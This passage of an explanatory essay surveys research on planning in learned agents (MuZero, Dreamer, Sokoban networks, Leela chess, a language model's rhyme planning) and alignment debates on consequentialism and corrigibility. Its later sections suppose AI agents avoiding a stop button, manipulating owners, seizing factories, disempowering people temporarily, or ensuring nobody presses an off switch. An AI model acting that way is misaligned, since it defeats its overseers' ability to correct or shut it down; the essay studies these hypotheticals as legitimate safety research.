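To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran tree search with the learned model and with the real game, each with and without the *policy prior*, the network's move probabilities. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model. Without the prior, search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than search with the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

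AlphaZero uses the prior to avoid spending search time on bad moves. In MuZero, the prior also keeps the search close to the model's training data, because it learns to imitate the agent's past choices, which produced that data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that early in training the model's errors along the searched paths were smaller with the prior than without it.

These results suggest that MuZero mostly knows the courses of action it has practiced and is less able to judge untried ones. However, the test put MuZero at a disadvantage, because random play is a poor substitute for the value network that was trained alongside the model. With the usual search, the agents did substantially better than their policy networks alone throughout training. Part of that advantage may have come from the value network, and He and colleagues suspect that the learned model helps mainly by giving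 the agent a richer way to represent values and policies.

### What the hidden states contain

A model may represent the state of its environment even if it isn't trained to. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity. MuZero wasn't trained to predict either, but plots of its hidden state, which had four numbers, showed that it had largely recovered the map of positions and velocities. It had stretched the map so that states a few moves apart lay close together.

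This doesn't mean that MuZero would keep the vase. Position and velocity both affect how soon the car escapes, so a model needs them to predict value accurately. A better test would have included something visible but irrelevant to value, such as a flag that changes colour.

de Vries and colleagues also compared two ways of reaching a hidden state. The representation function can encode what the agent sees after each move, or the dynamics function can work forwards from the first observation alone. The two paths should coincide if the model predicts its own future codes, but they ended up in different regions of the hidden space. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the next hidden state among the things that MuZero's model predicts. Since MuZero's loss never checks that state, it is a prediction only in a weak sense.

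Even so, the imagined codes were useful. The researchers "blindfolded" the agents by showing them the true state only at intervals. The models had trained on three-step predictions, but all the agents could still solve Mountain Car when they saw the state every tenth step. One agent, trained with an extra term to keep the two paths together, solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps, though this result comes from a single run.

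In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) turned MuZero's hidden states back into pictures for small-board Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and three Atari games. In the board games, the pictures showed the stones accurately for the first few predicted moves and became blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or vanished sooner, and in Breakout the ball was sometimes missing even from the picture of the current screen.

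Guei and colleagues got these pictures by adding a loss that trains the network to keep enough information to redraw the screen, so the pictures can't establish what an ordinary MuZero keeps. An object missing from a picture is also weak evidence that the network has lost it. The Breakout agent scored about 359 points a game, which would be hard to do without some information about the ball. But the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out hardly affects the picture's accuracy.

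Predicting richer features doesn't guarantee accurate values either. *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Kang and colleagues, 2022) examined agents that learn to predict the features of future states. The values computed from those predictions were consistently off, possibly because two states can look alike but lead to very different returns. The agents did better when they were also trained to make each imagined state give the same action values as the real one.

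### Averages that no day matches

Chance can also make a predicted value differ from every possible outcome. If the large parcel is there on 70 percent of days, a deterministic model's single prediction of 2.1 leads the robot to the right choice, even though the robot never finds a parcel worth 2.1. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions a deterministic model can give the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. This supports MuZero's usual deterministic design, but it also means that a model can predict values accurately without representing the separate possibilities.

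Replacing the deterministic model with one that draws outcomes at random brings a different problem. Voelcker and colleagues show that losses like MuZero's then penalize the model for the spread of its own predictions. If each prediction is a single random draw, the average loss is

(model's average value − true average value)² + variance of the model's values

apart from a constant that the model can't affect. Suppose the model can predict only "parcel", worth 3, or "no parcel", worth 0, and gives "parcel" a probability p. With the true probability of 0.7, the first term is 0 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 9 = 1.89. With p = 1, the first term is (3 − 2.1)² = 0.81 and the variance is 0. The loss is therefore lower if the model is certain that the parcel will be there. At a discount of 0.9, the robot then values going right at 2.7 instead of 1.89, and passes up the small parcel worth 2.

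Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions, estimating their variance and subtracting it from the loss. In the example, this leaves only the first term, and p = 0.7 gives the lowest loss. They also recommend training the value function separately, because MuZero's combined loss pulls together the values of different states that could follow from the same situation. The correction clearly improved agents trained with a MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid robots. It made less difference for simulated dogs, where stochastic models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator was deterministic.

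### Whether search seeks out optimistic errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and an estimate can be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 6 and the model values it correctly. Ten unfamiliar plans are worth 4 each, and the model's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. A planner that compares the familiar plan with one unfamiliar plan chooses wrong half the time. Searching more plans makes the result worse, and a planner that compares all eleven chooses wrong with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or about 99.9 percent.

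MuZero has some protection against this. Its policy prior steers the search away from unfamiliar plans, and its tree search averages many value estimates instead of relying on the highest. Guei and colleagues found that averaging over 15 or more predicted steps greatly reduced the value errors in Go, where the model's estimates were too high about as often as they were too low. Averaging made no difference in Pong, apparently because the errors were all in the same direction.

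They also varied the number of simulations per move. In Go and Gomoku, agents kept improving with more simulations. In Pong, scores stayed the same, since the game is easy to master. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, far beyond the 50 that MuZero normally uses in Atari.

We would expect that fall if the worry were right, but it could have another cause. Larger searches look further ahead, where the model's errors in both directions are larger, and Guei and colleagues suggest accumulated error as the explanation. The study by He and colleagues measured the size of the model's errors but not their direction, so its failed searches don't settle the matter either. A direct test would compare the search's value estimate for its chosen plan with the return the plan brings. If the estimate exceeded the return by more and more as the search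 grew, the search would be favoring plans whose value the model overestimates.

Yudkowsky expected training to correct such errors in his imagined Minecraft agent, but training can correct them only in plans that the agent tries. The results of He and colleagues suggest that errors persist in untried plans, and a new reward or a larger search could lead the agent to consider those plans.

### Value as a kind of forecast

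On one reading, MuZero estimates how good things will be without first predicting what will happen. The diagonal moves in the four-room grid support this reading because the model predicts their value correctly even though it is wrong about what happens. The vase example supports it too. A planner that predicted the vase would break could apply a new preference about vases immediately, but the robot with the merged model would have to relearn part of that model.

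The opposing reply is that an agent needs to predict only value in order to choose. By Yudkowsky's own account, an agent with uncertain forecasts compares its options by expected utility, and two agents that assign the same expected utilities will make the same choices. All forecasters also leave things out. Someone planning a drive doesn't predict the colours of the cars they will pass, but they are still choosing by consequences. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls MuZero a planning-oriented latent world model, which is a reasonable name for a model that covers only as much of the world as planning needs.

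The reply is convincing about choices within the game that MuZero trained on. MuZero uses search to estimate the reward each move will bring, and it chooses a move by comparing these estimates. If its model is accurate, also requiring it to represent the outcome itself would exclude MuZero from consequentialism over something that doesn't affect its choices.

But alignment writers also use the word "consequentialist" to support predictions that require more than a model of value. A paperclip maximizer has to predict the results of improving itself before it has ever done so, and MuZero's model is weakest at predicting the results of untried actions. People also assume that the maximizer could use the same knowledge if its goal changed to making staples. A value-equivalent model supports this only if the old goal already required the distinctions that the new one depends on. An agent trained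 on many goals has to predict more values correctly, so it can treat fewer states as equivalent. This is the idea behind a theorem that general agents contain world models.

This does not make a value-only model safe. If a person with a stop button halts half of the robot's trips to the large parcel, going right is worth less, so an accurate model has to include the button's effect but can leave out the vase. Training for value alone therefore tends to keep information about whatever interferes with the reward, including human control, and to discard information about things that people care about but forgot to reward. The model might represent the button only as "half of these trips end early", without representing the person. That would be enough for the robot to avoid the button, though perhaps not enough for it to plan to push the person who holds it.

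### A test for the vase

An experiment could determine which distinctions a particular model keeps. The experimenter would train MuZero on the two-route task, with no reward for sparing the vase and no added loss for reconstructing observations. Each morning, the experimenter would place the vase at random on the left or right route, where the camera can see it. The robot could then predict a breakage only by combining where it sees the vase with the route it plans to take.

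The next step is to freeze the representation and dynamics functions, use the dynamics function to predict the hidden state one step along each route, and train a small classifier to tell from that state whether the vase has broken. The classifier should succeed on these predicted states, because success on the encoding of the current camera image would show only that the vase was visible. It should also do better than the same classifier trained on an untrained network's hidden states, which may preserve much of the image by chance.

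A successful classifier would show that the model contains the information, but not that the planner can use it. To test that, one could freeze the two functions, lower the reward for arriving with a broken vase to 6, and retrain only the parts that predict reward, value and moves. If the model still represents whether the vase is broken, its estimates should move towards 9 for the safe route and 5.4 for the other, and the robot should take the safe route even on floor plans left out of the retraining. If the model represents both routes the same way, both estimates will stay near their average of 7.2 however long the retraining lasts.

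## Whether a network that runs no search can still be planning

Dreamer's actor learns from imagined futures but doesn't use them when it acts. The trained warehouse robot goes right because of its weights, the numbers that training set in its network. Either the trained actor, the training process, or the two together chose that action based on its predicted consequences.

An air conditioner is a simpler case. Arbital describes it as an object somebody selected because running it would produce cold air. The designer, not the machine, did the forecasting. By analogy, Dreamer's training is the consequentialist and the actor is its product. The training fits Yudkowsky's definition quite well, and it can evaluate trips the robot has never made. Model-free training reinforces only what has already worked, so it is closer to natural selection.

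The answer changes if the robot keeps training while it works. Suppose somebody empties the right-hand shelf for good, and the robot's camera can't see the shelf from where it starts. A robot with frozen weights will keep going right every morning. The model-free robot, if it is still learning, turns left after three wasted trips. A Dreamer robot that trains overnight makes one wasted trip, corrects its model, imagines finding nothing on the right, and may go left the next morning. The actor and the training process together then forecast, compare and act, with a delay of one night. So a claim that Dreamer is a consequentialist should specify whether it is still training.

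A frozen actor might still do some forecasting, because training can produce abilities in a network that its designers didn't put there. Researchers have investigated this by measuring how much worse a trained agent performs without its search and by looking inside networks that never had a built-in search.

### How much search adds at the moment of acting

Search once made a large difference in Go. In 2017, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with tree search and 3,055 when the network played its first choice without searching. Elo measures playing strength, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

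Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison for chess. Their tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, each with and without search:

| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
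| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search would score about 98 percent against its own policy network, and Leela about 96 percent.

The value network in the middle column is a borderline case. It only scores positions, so the program has to apply each legal move, score the resulting position, and pick the best move. Ruoss and colleagues count this as playing without search. But the program forecasts the outcome of every option one move ahead and outputs the action with the best forecast, which is enough to meet Yudkowsky's definition.

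*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates the uses of search in MuZero. MuZero searches to produce the targets its network learns from, to choose the actions that generate its training data, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that kept only some of these uses. The eight tasks included two Atari games, small-board Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling three simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

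| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (learning targets came from one step of look-ahead) | 46.7 |
| Learning targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and the final test | 100 |

The network had therefore gained most of the benefit of search before the test began. Searching at the end helped much only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. He and colleagues mention that search may have added little elsewhere because the policy was already as good as it could get. They found the gains from search in their own agents by testing throughout training, not only at the end.

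In tests that left out Go, Hamrick and colleagues also found that trained agents scored slightly worse with 625 simulations per move than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator during search raised scores by only about 2 points at the median. Breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, did far worse than the policy network alone, even with the real simulator. The value estimates seem to have been unreliable for actions the agent rarely took, and a search that relies on them without guidance from the policy picks bad moves.

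Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations, where it should be most useful. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but even with it, agents scored well below those trained directly on the new mazes. These results count against the expectation that planners adapt immediately to new situations. MuZero's search depends so heavily on the learned policy and value function that it performs poorly where they do.

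These results date from 2020 and cover games and simulated bodies, and Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many of the tasks didn't require much reasoning. Chess and Go do require it, and almost every game reaches positions that never came up in training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela as the strongest neural chess engine available, and Leela still runs a tree search on top of its network.

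### A network trained to reproduce the results of search

Ruoss and colleagues deliberately built the results of search into a network. They had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of a player's chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to reproduce the estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without working out what the board will look like afterwards. The word "amortized" in their title refers to doing the planning once, during training, and reusing the results whenever the program chooses a move.

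The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 percent for AlphaZero using 400 simulations per move. In fast online games, the network reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

The network can't have done this by looking up stored positions, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzles started from a position in the training data. It could still have relied on memorized patterns. A network could learn thousands of regularities, such as which arrangements of pieces tend to favour a knight sacrifice, and add them up without following any line of play.

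The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained have weaknesses like those of a player without a plan. In one winning position, a smaller version with 9 million parameters could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Its estimated chance of winning was near 100 percent for both moves, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing the shorter line. On the next move it might switch to a different winning line, and a program that keeps switching can fail to win. The problem arises partly because the training data gave every forced checkmate the same score. Ruoss and colleagues worked around it by letting Stockfish choose among the best moves once the game was practically won, so the ratings against people and programs depend slightly on search.

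According to Arbital, an AI that imitates a person doing consequentialist reasoning "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere". The same reasoning suggests that a network that imitates Stockfish has to plan, even if it runs no search. But "must" seems too strong, at least for an imperfect imitation, because a large enough collection of patterns might agree with Stockfish's search most of the time. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks with the same number of parameters usually played better, up to about 16 layers. That would make sense if the network worked through a line of play layer by layer, but it would make equal sense if later layers built more complicated patterns out of simpler ones.

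### What would count as planning inside a network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose a definition that doesn't require a built-in model. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A plan here is a series of actions the agent might take. In an experiment, this comes down to three things to look for:

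- The network represents later actions, or their effects, before the agent takes them.
- Changing that representation changes what the agent does, in the way the new plan would lead one to expect.
- The network drops or repairs a plan when the plan would fail.

Researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier like the one in the vase test, to look for represented actions. A probe's success is weak evidence by itself, because if a robot always follows the same route, a probe can predict its next five turns from its position alone. So researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy with a baseline, either a probe on an untrained network, as in the vase test, or one that reads only the network's input.

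Researchers test for a causal effect by altering the network's internal numbers and checking whether its behavior changes. A memorized route would pass this test too. Suppose the warehouse robot has stored "right, then right again" as a fixed sequence. A probe could read the second step before the robot takes it, and editing the sequence would send the robot elsewhere. But the robot would run into a crate left in the aisle. Only the last item on the list distinguishes this robot from one that works out where its route leads.

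### Sokoban agents that nobody taught to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner makes the level impossible to solve.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model-free agent to play Sokoban. They avoided building in any particular planning method and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one if it was useful. Their network, called a *deep repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It runs through its layers several times before every move. Later studies examined a version with three layers that each run three times per move.

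In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent behaved as if it were planning, because it solved more levels when it had to wait eight steps before moving than when it could start at once. This benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent had become able to solve those without the wait. The agent also began walking in small circles in difficult positions, which gives the network more passes before it pushes a box.

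Extra time might help a network for reasons other than planning, so Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto each square, and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, yet it did far better than a probe that used the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

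The arrows changed in ways that look like search. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first formed a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that did. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate.

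To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the network's activations so that the squares on the short route represented "never", and added one arrow at the start of the long route.

| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
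|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90 to 99 percent | 28 to 34 percent |
| The path of a box | 56 to 81 percent | 4 to 32 percent |

The researchers drew only the first arrow of the long route, so the three-layer network had to fill in the rest. This is hard to explain if the arrows just recorded a decision made elsewhere.

Several observations count against the view that the network has only learned what good routes look like and draws them by habit. The agent adapted its routes in levels unlike those it had trained on, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or vanished during play. Its internal routes also became readable at about the point in training when it began to benefit from extra time. The evidence is weakest for evaluation, which Bush and colleagues support with examples from individual levels and not with a count of how often the network catches its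 own mistakes.

Taufeeque and colleagues filled some of that gap in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) by tracing part of the calculation. They found that particular channels of the network's memory hold planned pushes, with each channel assigned a direction. The connections between these channels encode how a push changes a box's position, and they extend a route one square at a time. Where a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow in its place. Training therefore produced part of a model of the game, though the agent's designers had not given it one.

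It is unclear how far this generalizes. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a simplified Pac-Man. But the DRC's memory has the same shape as the board and its layers run repeatedly, which suits route-finding very well. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

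### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network is a closer match for Dreamer's actor because it also learned from planning done outside the network, through the visit counts of a tree search. It makes a single pass through its 15 layers for each position, so it can't repeat a calculation until a plan works, as the Sokoban agent can.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network without its search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each side's turn counts as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The network keeps separate numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could look for the third move in the numbers for the square where the piece would land.

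The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position where the solution no longer works. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered run into the original one. Doing this in the tenth layer, for the square where the third move lands, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For squares with no obvious connection to the puzzle, the largest reduction in each position averaged only 0.55.

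Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information back from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other components follow the way particular pieces move. When they stopped these components from spreading information about what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Of their results, this comes closest to showing a forecast, because the network seems to use what the piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, versus 15 percent for a probe of an untrained network.

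Jenner and colleagues looked only at positions where look-ahead was likely. In 83 percent of their puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They also followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good moves. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's. Still, it shows that later moves in a line affect whether the network chooses it. Cruz also found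 faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

Cruz's results also give sceptics some support. The component that carries information backwards responds to the pattern of landing squares. It is most active when the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another, and it can respond to a line with that pattern even if the network prefers a different move. Cruz concludes that the evidence can't settle whether the network truly plans or matches patterns in a sophisticated way.

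Sandmann and colleagues found a different reason for caution when they read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, many of them on the player's next turn.

The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles, where the tests that Jenner and colleagues used gave similar results with somewhat smaller effects. But the last few layers increasingly favoured safe play. The correct move was usually a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost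 129.

In this program, the three parts of Yudkowsky's definition can operate separately. The network looks ahead. Its separate value output rates the position after the correct move higher in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but only if someone sets up both positions and runs the network on them. The move it plays, however, comes from a bias toward caution that works well in ordinary games. This bias was not the training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average. With enough search, the full engine also finds the correct moves.

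### Rhymes in a language model

Language models write one word or fragment at a time, but in 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes comes up with possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before it starts writing that line. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before it had written any of the second line, its internal activity already included the words "rabbit" and "habit", and it went on to write a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

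The rival explanation is that the model has seen so many couplets that it can predict a likely rhyme from the first line and fill in the second from learned patterns. The inserted word makes this less convincing, because the model had to write a sensible line leading to a word that the first line didn't make likely. But planning in Bush and colleagues' sense requires more than a target, and the experiment doesn't show the model rejecting a word because the line wouldn't work.

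The result also doesn't hold for every model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) applied stricter tests to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, and found that the model improvised its rhymes on the same task. When it wrote code, it planned in some places and improvised in others, even on similar problems.

Language models also seem to override correct answers, as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but its late layers replaced it with one that followed false examples in the prompt or agreed with the user.

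| | Represents later actions | Changing them changes the choice | Drops a plan that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sokoban agent | Yes, across the whole board | Yes, in most of the test levels | Yes in individual levels, and part of the mechanism is known |
| Leela's policy network | Yes for the third move, faintly for the seventh | Yes, but the last layers can override it | Not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Yes, the word that ends the line | Yes | Not shown, though it finds another rhyme if researchers suppress the first |

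### Why "model-based" and "consequentialist" come apart

The terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe what designers put into an agent. The Sokoban agent is model-free, yet it is the best candidate for internal planning among the networks discussed here. According to Bush and colleagues, agents of its type even outperform MuZero at Sokoban. Dreamer is model-based, but its frozen actor may do no forecasting. Using these labels to decide which agents are consequentialists can therefore lead to errors in both directions.

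One could still equate planning with being model-based by calling any agent model-based if it has learned a model somewhere in its network. The Sokoban agent would then qualify, since its connections encode how pushes move boxes. But you could no longer tell from an agent's design whether it is model-based. You would have to examine the network's internals, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, and they succeeded only in part, for one small network playing one game.

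Yudkowsky was right to say only that the Pong program *might* lack a model, because the training method doesn't settle whether it has one. The Sokoban agent is a modest example of his worry that hard optimization could produce consequentialists inside a machine. Alignment researchers call a related possibility *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network carries out an optimization process of its own. The agent plans how to move boxes, which is harmless, but nobody explicitly trained it to plan, and researchers took years to confirm that it does.

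It would also be a mistake to predict Leela's moves from its look-ahead alone, because the prediction would be wrong on the forgotten puzzles, which number in the thousands. A habit of caution might keep a network from acting on a harmful plan it has worked out. That would be reassuring for safety, but a small adjustment to Leela was enough to remove the habit in most of the puzzles.

Experiments could test whether Dreamer's actor plans internally, but Bush and colleagues' procedure would need one change. They compared their probes with probes that read the raw board. Dreamer's actor reads an input that includes, instead of raw images, a memory that the world model has trained to predict what comes next. A probe could therefore find traces of the near future there even if the actor did nothing with them. A fair comparison would use a probe that reads the actor's input. Evidence of planning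 would have to be something that probes find in the actor but not in its input, such as a route to the far shelf that changes when a crate blocks the aisle.

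## What a planning agent's preferences are about

A planner in reinforcement learning maximizes expected return, so its preferences are about whatever the reward depends on. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) defines the reward as a function of the current state and the action the agent takes in it. The return adds up these rewards, so it depends on the whole course of events and not only the final state. Suppose the warehouse robot loses a point for every step it spends in a corridor reserved for people. Two routes of the same length can leave the world in the same state, with the same parcel at the same shelf, and still have different returns.

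In chess, only the ending earns a reward, so protecting the queen (Van Roy's example) matters only if it helps to win. MuZero's search works the same way whether rewards come only at the end or also along the way, so planning alone doesn't make an agent care only about final outcomes.

A reward can also depend on the past. To reward the robot for going back the way it came, the designers need a record of its earlier steps, and they can put that record into the state. Van Roy describes an agent that builds its state by updating the previous one with each action A and observation O:

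Sₜ₊₁ = g(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

A reward that depends only on states can express a preference about histories if the states contain enough of the past. For example, an hour after a robot leaves a reserved corridor, the state could still record that the robot used it.

### Future states and other preferences

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean preferences about the state of the world after a course of action ends, mainly long after. An agent with other kinds of preferences can take anything into account, including what happens while it carries out the plan.

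He illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer whom Yudkowsky had described as irrational. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and so on. This wastes money if the customer cares which pizza is on the table at the end. But a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth is paying a small amount for entertainment. The two behave identically, but only the first is failing by their own standards.

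Byrnes draws the distinction because he wants AI to be *corrigible*. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, repairs its off switch if it breaks, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone uses it. He doubts that preferences purely about future states can produce this behaviour. Instead, he sketches a paperclip maker that considers many plans and does three things with each:

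1. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe".
2. It judges how well the plan fits the concept "the humans will remain in control".
3. It combines the two judgements, perhaps as a weighted average, and uses the result to rank the plan.

The concept "people end up in control" is about the future state of the world, while "people remain in control" also covers the time before it. An AI that only wanted people to end up in control could disempower them now and hand power back much later. Byrnes expects AI to be able to learn concepts that cover a stretch of time, as people do with "going to the football game", which includes the trip there, the match and what follows.

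Byrnes concludes that consequentialism "is not all-or-nothing", because an agent can care about future paperclips and also about how it gets them. The paperclip maker still has consequentialist cognition by the Arbital definition, since it forecasts where its plans lead and picks the one it prefers. Byrnes also thinks it would keep its restraint, because a plan to remove that restraint would score badly on human control. He accepts that the agent might remove the restraint by accident, and that an AI caring only about paperclips would make more of them. He considers it a hard, open question how the learned concepts would hold up in strange situations.

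### Objections to the proposal

One commenter asked how the AI should combine its two judgements, and whether any combination would be both safe and useful. Suppose it gives each plan a score from 0 to 1 on both concepts:

| Plan | Paperclips | Human control | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the factories | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Do what the owners have agreed to | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
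| Subtly manipulate the owners | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The average and the product both rule out seizing the factories but favour manipulation. In a weighted average, the agreed plan scores highest when human control gets between 60 and about 86 percent of the weight, and doing nothing scores highest above that. A designer could choose a weight in that range for these four plans, but a more capable planner would find other plans, and some might score well on "control" without leaving people in control.

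The commenter wanted Byrnes to express the preference mathematically and test it in a toy environment, because researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had worked on corrigibility for years without finding a coherent version. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts yet. He said he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to present a plan that works, and that he had since become somewhat more sceptical of the approach.

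Another commenter pointed out that, contrary to Byrnes's account, earlier corrigibility research had already used more than future states. One paper defined its reward over histories, another defined utility over every action and observation in a three-step scenario, and a third gave a reward at each step. The commenter suggested that future-state preferences were a simplification for thought experiments and hadn't limited this research. Byrnes corrected the post. The correction weakens his explanation of why earlier attempts failed, since researchers could already use preferences over histories and still hadn't solved the problem.

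Byrnes and a commenter also disagreed about what Yudkowsky means. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" for the search that finds solutions to new problems, and that he thinks of preferences as covering how a whole universe unfolds. For example, an agent might want diamonds while the stars burn and paperclips afterwards. Byrnes answered that this is still a preference about future states in his sense, because it doesn't depend on what happens during the plan. He pointed to Yudkowsky's writing on corrigibility, much of which he thinks makes sense only if the AI cares purely about the future, but he later withdrew his claim about Yudkowsky's view. The Arbital definition supports the commenter on the meaning of the word, because it describes an agent that prefers Y and puts no limit on when Y happens.

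Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and "deontological" if it scores actions directly, as when an AI learns to imitate people. An outcome can be everything the agent observes over time, so a preference about what happens during a plan may still count as consequentialist. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective brings about catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This result can therefore still apply to an agent that scores histories instead of final states.

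A history also doesn't always show whether an AI would obey its off switch, because if nobody presses the switch, the history is the same either way. An AI that prefers histories in which every press leads to a shutdown could satisfy this preference by making sure that nobody presses the switch. One commenter concluded that corrigibility concerns what *would* happen if people chose differently. Byrnes said that the concept he had in mind would involve such alternatives too.

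### Every behaviour is optimal for some preference

Allowing preferences over histories makes it harder to say what it means to have preferences at all. Yudkowsky argues that powerful AI will have a consistent utility function, but in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah replied that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. To construct one for any policy, let h be the history so far and a the next action:

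U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy always gets the highest score because the score was built from it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which argues against Shah's conclusion, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature's utility function could return 1 for whatever it actually does.

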